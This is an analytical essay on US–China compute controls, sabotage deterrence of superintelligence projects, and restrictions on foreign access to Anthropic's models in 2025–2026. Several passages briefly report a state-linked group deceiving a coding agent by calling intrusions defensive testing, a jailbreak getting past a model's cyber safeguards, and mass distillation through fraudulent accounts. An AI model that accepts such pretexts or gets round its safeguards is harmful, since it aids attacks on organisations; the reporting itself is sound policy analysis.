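One explanation for Beijing's mild response is that each country can hurt the other too badly to risk a break. The United States needs Chinese magnets badly enough that it retreated in 2025. China needs foreign computing power, and if it imposed new controls on minerals, Washington could respond with more chip controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, thinks Beijing wants above all to stop a spiral of restrictions and sees Trump as its best hope for that.

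That restraint has clear limits on the American side. Washington issued the November rule days before a summit, although it knew what China could do with minerals. It may have judged that Beijing wouldn't carry out its threat, and so far Beijing hasn't. Or the decision may have had little to do with Beijing. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang, the leading opponent of chip controls, resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for chip diversion. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, and members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of weakness. A week after the rule, Huang was back in his job with Trump's support. A government this divided may not respond predictably to a foreign threat, however much damage the threat could do.

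Others think Beijing is buying time. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that its priority is to end China's dependence on the United States within two or three years. The truce gave China time to write the April decrees and to use rare earths in another dispute. In January 2026 it restricted sales of heavy rare earths to Japanese companies, and in February it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations that it said supplied Japan's military. Neither move was a response to chip controls. China had developed its rare earth restrictions largely in its dispute with Washington, but could now use them against other countries.

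Beijing's behaviour in November is consistent with both explanations, that it values the truce for itself and that it only needs time. Suppose restoring the minerals ban would bring China a benefit of 5 by putting pressure on Washington, but a loss of 8 through new tariffs and lost chips. China would hold back under either explanation. If better domestic chips later reduced the loss to 4, a government that only needed time would restore the ban.

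China's refusal of the H200 is better evidence that it is waiting until it depends less on Washington. A government content to depend on American chips would have let its companies buy them freely, but Beijing accepted a real loss to reduce that dependence later. It may have refused the chips because it expected another ban, which would make the refusal defensive, but China would still have less reason for restraint as its dependence fell. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) expect the latest curbs to speed up the shift to domestic chips.

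The United States is trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. Mines and refineries are slow to build, but they are much simpler than an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, so the United States may well stop needing Chinese magnets before China stops needing foreign chips. If Beijing expects that, it has a reason to use its leverage in the next two or three years, while that leverage is strongest.

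## Whether compute restrictions could lead to the use of force, 2022 to 2026

China has answered American chip controls with subsidies, smuggling and its own controls on mineral exports. As far as the public record shows, no restriction on compute has led to armed conflict. Some analysts worry that one could, either because a China with few chips from Taiwan has less to lose by attacking the island, or because governments may sabotage or bomb AI projects they fear. Others want governments to be ready to use force, because they doubt that a limit on AI development can hold without it.

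### What China would lose in a war over Taiwan

Most of the world's advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's, come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Some people call these factories a silicon shield, because China's economy needs their products and an attack would probably stop production. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that American controls weaken the shield. If China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it would lose less when the factories stop, while the United States would lose as much as before. He would rather let China buy chips made in Taiwan and deny it the machines to make its own.

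His argument matters only if the prospect of losing chips is a large part of what deters China from going to war. In the invented figures below, controls reduce the chips China would lose in a war from 10 to 4.

| Invented case | Gain from attacking | Loss of chips | Other losses | Net result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy other losses, no controls | 60 | 10 | 80 | −30 |
| Heavy other losses, controls | 60 | 4 | 80 | −24 |
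| Lighter other losses, no controls | 60 | 10 | 53 | −3 |
| Lighter other losses, controls | 60 | 4 | 53 | 3 |

The controls affect China's decision whether to start a war only when the other losses are light enough for the controls to turn a small net loss into a small gain. So they could tip China into war only if its leaders were already close to starting one.

The other losses would probably be heavy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by nearly 17% in its first year, and American output by nearly 7%. Lost chips account for part of these declines, but China imports most of its oil and sells goods all over the world, so a war would threaten much more than its chip supply.

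China also still depends on Taiwan. The controls cover AI chips and particular companies such as Huawei, so TSMC can make other chips for Chinese customers, and in 2025 it made a phone processor for Xiaomi. By ChinaTalk's estimate, foreign chips provided about two-thirds of China's compute in early 2026, and TSMC made most of them. Chips inside China would keep working during a war, but the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad are in countries that could cut off access as soon as fighting began. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips therefore strengthens Thompson's argument, because it has already taken away compute that China could otherwise lose by going to war.

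Beijing may not want the dependence that Thompson hopes to preserve. It turned away most of the H200s that Washington offered, possibly because it might someday attack Taiwan and doesn't want its data centres to rely on factories there.

China's political reasons for wanting Taiwan are much older than the island's chip industry. The Communist government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and a 2005 Chinese law provides for force if the island secedes or the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. Several of China's largest recent military exercises around Taiwan followed political events, including US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and Taiwanese President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024. Beijing presented them as responses to Taiwanese separatism and foreign support for it, not to chip controls. Governments don't always announce their motives, but this pattern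 gives little support to the idea that chip controls are pushing China towards war.

Unlike Japan, which hoped to capture oil, China couldn't expect to capture chips by force. TSMC's factories need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of skilled engineers, and an occupied factory would soon lose most of them.

An invasion would also be very difficult. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. Xi has since removed many senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

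In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies published the results of a wargame in which players fought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The researchers based the rules on historical operations and weapons data, and varied assumptions such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from its bases. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone. Every game began after Beijing had decided to attack, so the results don't show whether chip controls make a war more likely.

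Chinese leaders might, however, care less about their own chips than about America's. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's in computing power. If they believed that AI would decide the future balance of power, they might think each year of peace added to an American lead they could never overcome. Using force to stop Taiwan's chip factories would then be a preventive war of the kind Powell modelled. China might be able to do this with a blockade instead of an invasion, because Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply.

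Even so, stopping production would leave most of the American lead in place. China had about a seventh of the world's advanced compute in early 2026, and in a war it would probably lose the part it rented abroad. At Huawei's expected 2026 production rate, China would need more than 15 years to match what everyone else already had, even if none of its chips wore out. TSMC has also begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona. To attack for this reason, Chinese leaders would have to think that AI was worth a war and that freezing a very large American lead would be enough.

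### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a much more forceful restriction than chip controls. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence alone must expect rivals to sabotage the project.

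*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might find a way round its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. According to the paper, the most likely way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. The developers might also lose control of the result, which would threaten even their allies. The paper adds that advanced AI needs large, expensive data centres that a capable state could find and disrupt.

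If these premises are right, states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. MAIM is supposed to make this less chaotic by having governments tell each other what they won't tolerate, escalate in steps from mild interference, and work towards inspections.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterwards. Unlike chip controls, sabotage is available to a state that is behind in AI and wants to hold back the leader, so the United States would be a target as well as a restricting state.

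The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper accepts that states won't just watch a rival build it, but doubts that MAIM would deter anybody. Developers automate AI research gradually, so a government could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and foreign spies would know less. Once thousands of AI systems were doing research unaided, it might be too late to respond.

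Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, and that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out where the limit is. This is a good defence of vague threats, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. The United States would have much weaker evidence about what a foreign laboratory was doing than about whether its own power grid had failed.

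*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers how much warning China would get of an American superintelligence. A transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond, but an unexpected breakthrough could catch it unprepared. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses the same weakness in deterrence.

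Even a good intelligence agency will raise mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Suppose it examines 200 suspected projects, of which 10 are in violation. It detects 90% of the real violations and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190 projects. It raises 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 68% of its alarms are false. An agency would normally look for more evidence before recommending an attack, but fear of a sudden breakthrough would push it to act early.

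Inspections that cut the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the share of alarms that are false to about 17%. This is a strong reason for the inspections that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs good information about its rival before it can make a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The 2025 bombing is a discouraging example, since it left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's uranium.

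### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

A threat of sabotage also has to be strong enough to make a government give up. MIRI expects sabotage mainly to cause delay, because developers can often return to an earlier saved version of a model and can spread their work over many sites. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other in secret while both kept making progress. The sample is limited, as the essay acknowledges, and the players had little to lose by continuing, unlike a real government that might be starting a war.

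*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise about competition over AI. In 2024 its organisers described what they had learned from 43 games and concluded that AI races were destabilising. They based this on their own observations of imaginary crises, so the games are more useful for finding possible chains of events than for estimating how likely those events are.

The threat of sabotage can fail to deter a state even if sabotage would usually succeed. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argue that giving up a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government and the remaining work costs 10. If sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, going ahead is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would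 have to work more than 90% of the time to make the government stop, or more than 99% of the time if success were worth 1,000.

This result poses a problem for MAIM, because rivals want to sabotage superintelligence due to its enormous value. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI projects, which would carry a much higher risk of war.

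Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. If it ignored every warning and mild interference, other states would at least know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a government facing such a response would continue regardless of the consequences. Their arguments support MAIM more as a way to delay a state than as a way to deter it.

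Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether a state could get a decisive lead, since American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart. If they are right, neither government has much reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a few months into an insurmountable lead, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed the possibility. Nobody has tested either claim, but a government that feared a recursion might act before it knew who was right.

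Analysts also disagree about whether developers should protect their data centres. MAIM depends on keeping them vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that attacks achieve little and rivals have less reason to attempt them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would also rely on resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

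*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Protection would probably make attacks less common, but a government that still wanted to stop a well-protected project might start with something much closer to war. Protecting a project is therefore safest when rivals don't think their survival depends on stopping it.

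The victim of sabotage might also hit back. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Seth Baum and colleagues suggested threats of retaliation could protect essential AI infrastructure and help rival AI powers coexist. MAIM, by contrast, would use attacks on such infrastructure to keep the peace. Both ideas appeal to deterrence, but if one government followed the first and its rival followed the second, they could easily end up fighting. The attacker would think it was stopping a bid for domination, while its rival would think it was answering an unprovoked attack.

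Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. That is a fair reply to critics who assume governments would otherwise leave each other's projects alone. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify disrupting a rival's bid for superintelligence. If that happened, MAIM would have made attacks more acceptable. Open threats might also provoke a target, as the research by Dafoe and his colleagues suggests.

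### Who would have reason to attack first

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether governments might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

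Their later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, how much a state would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. Slow adoption would reduce the pressure, because a trailing state could still hope to catch up.

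The more dangerous state here may be the one in the lead, although most warnings about chip controls concern an angry target. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what it had and might have better weapons, while a state trying to stop a rival from building AGI first would have to guess how close the rival was. Chip controls could reduce the danger by keeping the rival far enough behind that the leader felt no need to attack. They could also increase it by helping to create a monopoly that the leader later wanted to defend.

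The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, though some Americans recommended it. That fits the judgement that preventive wars are unlikely. It is limited evidence about AGI, because the United States had few bombs in those years and expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build one.

The risk that compute restrictions lead to the use of force depends heavily on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives several answers. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the models of preventive war, argues in his chapter that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The attacker would have to carry out an enormously complex operation that it could never test in realistic conditions,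 while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them. Fearon also does not expect missile defence to be perfect.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still protect its most important interests, so it has much less reason to start a preventive war. But AGI might help in a fight over less vital territory. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

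Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack because it wrongly thought that AGI would make its nuclear weapons useless. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND research that the better leaders understand how powerful AI might become, the more tempted they may be to attack. Officials who justify chip controls by saying that AI will decide the balance of power may therefore increase the risk of an attack, even if they only want to slow a rival down.

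RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic result. It models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, with invented scores, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. In the RAND model, adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the competition worse.

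The result depends on how much a country would gain by winning alone. If the lone saboteur might lose control of its own AI, its payoff could fall from 4 to 2. Each country would then prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same, but it would still sabotage a rival it distrusted. The model works out the consequences of certain beliefs about AGI and is not evidence that governments hold them.

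### Enforcing a halt on states that refuse it

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone want more than a balance between rivals. In a 2023 TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to training the most advanced AI. As MIRI quotes him, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the rules. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of one.

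Whether bombing a data centre makes sense depends heavily on how dangerous that data centre is. Suppose bombing it brings a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, an expected loss of 50 million lives. If leaving it alone brings a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800 million, and bombing is much less harmful. If leaving it alone brings only a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 8 million, and bombing is far worse. The expected losses are equal when that chance is about 0.6%.

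Expert estimates of the real figure span a much wider range than 0.1% to 10%. A government that refused to halt would probably believe the figure was low, so it would see the strike as an unprovoked attack on its industry. Its rivals would have to convince it beforehand that they believed the figure was high and would risk nuclear war because of it.

In 2025 researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft treaty that relies on agreement between the strongest AI powers. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research leading towards superintelligence, and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how they were used. The draft also provides for measures against a state that goes ahead anyway, with force as a last resort. Because China would join voluntarily, nobody would have to force the second-strongest AI power to halt. Russia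 and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but neither can make advanced AI chips, so the coalition could hold them back mainly by cutting off their chip supply. The draft offers no comparable way to restrain China or the United States if either refuses to join or later leaves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set size. Chips would carry built-in limits, a registry would record who owned them, and governments would license their sale. Regulators could seize illegal chips and fine data centres. These measures could work well in countries whose governments support the pause, but a foreign regulator can't fine a data centre in a country that rejects it. Stopping large training runs there would depend mainly on export controls.

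Compute restrictions would probably fail against China, even at a fairly high limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible initial limit for a training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of capacity could reach that limit in about 29 days. Those chips have little more than 1% of the computing power Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, so China could easily exceed the limit. Better training methods will also let developers build more capable models with less computing power, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the limit regularly.

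MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Other countries could see a chip factory much more easily than an advance in AI research, and they would have longer to respond. But an earlier line would also cover more ordinary industry. If the Chinese government rejected the halt, it would have to treat its main chipmakers' factories as possible military targets, even though they also make chips for phones and cars.

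In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work and no great power could have vetoed punishment for violations. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues which found that the Soviet Union, then the weaker power, rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The researchers contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability requires.

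Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not led governments to use force against a nuclear-armed state that rejected it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments responded with sanctions and negotiations, and none has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites.

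## Restrictions on allies and on access to models, 2025 to 2026

Japan, the Soviet Union and China were rivals of the governments that restricted them. In January 2025, however, the United States announced limits on how many AI chips many friendly countries could buy. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two best models, with no exception for allies. Friendly countries are less likely than rivals to retaliate with force or a ban on mineral exports, but they may look for a supplier that can't cut them off, as Europe did when it built Galileo.

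### Caps on chips for friendly countries

In its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and a few close allies.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Germany | No cap |
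| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Mexico and India | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap, and data-centre operators that passed a security review could import far more. The caps would have mattered most to countries that wanted very large data centres of their own. The EU plans several AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, so one would have needed twice the basic allowance of a middle-tier country.

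The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The tiers gave ten EU members unlimited access and capped the other 17, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, also complained. International Business Times' *China Slams US 'Bullying' Over New Chip Warnings* reports that some American lawmakers feared the rule would lead countries to buy AI chips from China, and that Nvidia and AMD lobbied against it.

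On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. Foreign governments and American chipmakers had both asked for this, so it is hard to say whose complaints mattered more. We don't know whether the capped countries would have turned to Chinese chips, but Huawei could not have supplied many, since it couldn't meet demand in China.

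Washington also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export controls. Middle-tier countries therefore escaped a cap on American chips but faced a new risk if they bought Chinese ones. Beijing called the warning bullying and said that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. It made that threat much more specific in Decree 835 the following April.

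The United Arab Emirates, another middle-tier country, moved closer to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. A country that wants the best chips and can buy them from only one place may respond to restrictions by aligning more closely with the state that imposes them.

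### Ways to shut users out of a model

To restrict access to a model, a company has to know whom to refuse.

| Basis for refusal | What the company checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, phone number, payment card | Users can route their traffic through another country or buy from a reseller |
| Ownership | Company records | Shell companies and personal accounts |
| Nationality | Identity papers of every user | One business account may serve thousands of people |
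| Vetting | Each customer, before access begins | Practical only for a limited number of customers |

OpenAI and Anthropic have long refused to serve users in China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and excluded any company more than half owned by companies based in China or in other countries it doesn't serve, even if the customer operated elsewhere. No government had ordered the change. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that some had been reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

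China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. Chinese companies competed for the customers. Z.AI offered Claude users free credit and help moving to its models, and ByteDance later dropped Claude from Trae, its programming tool. Switching like this takes days, because a programmer can often change models by editing a few lines of code, though the new model may not be as good. The policy also offended at least one of Anthropic's own researchers, Yao Shunyu, who said the company's statements about China were part of his reason for leaving. He went to Google DeepMind, so the United States didn't lose his work.

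Limits based on location and ownership stop honest companies much better than they stop spies. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model that the work was defensive testing. The agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

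Nationality is harder to check than location or ownership. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many people use the model without logging in to it. Some of them may be foreign employees working in the United States, but a sales platform or an automated agent sends their requests, and the model's developer sees only the platform.

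Vetting is the most reliable method. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to models that are unusually good at hacking so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. But a company can't vet hundreds of millions of people this way, and the customers it knows best are likely to be in its own country. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the EU got access to an earlier Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations.

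### Copying a model through its answers

Even brief access can be valuable to a rival developer. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the strong model's weights, and it still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the trial and error of teaching a model to reason, write code or use tools.

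OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000.

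DeepSeek said in a 2025 paper that it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's answers, but that web pages in its data contained many of them. Critics of the American companies say those companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. That complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens a restriction. If a rival can learn much of what a model does in a few weeks of questioning, cutting off its access afterwards achieves little. Outsiders can't yet say how much of Chinese models' quality comes from distillation, because they can't see the accusers' account records or the accused companies' training data.

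### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including Anthropic's own employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.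 Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling models for such a reason would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

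The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never used either power to impose a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide.

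The government also had to show that using a model counts as exporting it. An American company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is legally exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users saw only its answers, and the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. It finds a close parallel in ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of technology. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The November rule on rented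 chips avoids much of this problem because it controls the delivery of chips to a data centre.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and a group of American organisations regained access to the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the controls.

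### The security case for cutting off access

The officials behind the order were worried about a real danger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone finds a way round Fable 5's safeguards, a foreign intelligence service could use those skills before Anthropic notices.

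*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the company's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the order was a reluctant last resort. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is one of Anthropic's main investors.

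Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same. If so, the order kept nothing from Chinese hackers that they couldn't already download. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it tested only the reported technique. The government may have feared that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would soon find a more dangerous one.

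Officials may also have been responding to a report, mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, though that account rests on a single source. Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while denying Britain access to American models.

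In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter within about two weeks that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a large allocation of compute. A narrower demand might have produced the same changes without cutting off hospitals and banks in allied countries. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard way to assess a model's risks or any remedy milder than a shutdown.

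Rozenshtein notes that the order, by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the model's weights, could also exclude some of the researchers best able to repair its safeguards. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that such treatment would persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home. That loss would be serious but hard to trace to one order, because the number of AI researchers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025 alone, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

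### Whether allies changed course

European politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and President Macron said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". The Commission had used almost the same words about the Diffusion Rule 17 months earlier.

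Statements are easy to make, so decisions, budgets and contracts are a better test of realignment. The order could not have caused the largest European measure, the Tech Sovereignty Package, which the Commission published on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The package covers chips, AI, data centres and cloud services. Among other things, it would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

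Fortune (2026) traces the urgency behind the package to an earlier incident, in which Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says that the June order reinforced Brussels' view of the United States as unreliable. The order may therefore help the package through the European Parliament or make the final laws stricter, but only changes made after 12 June could be effects of the order.

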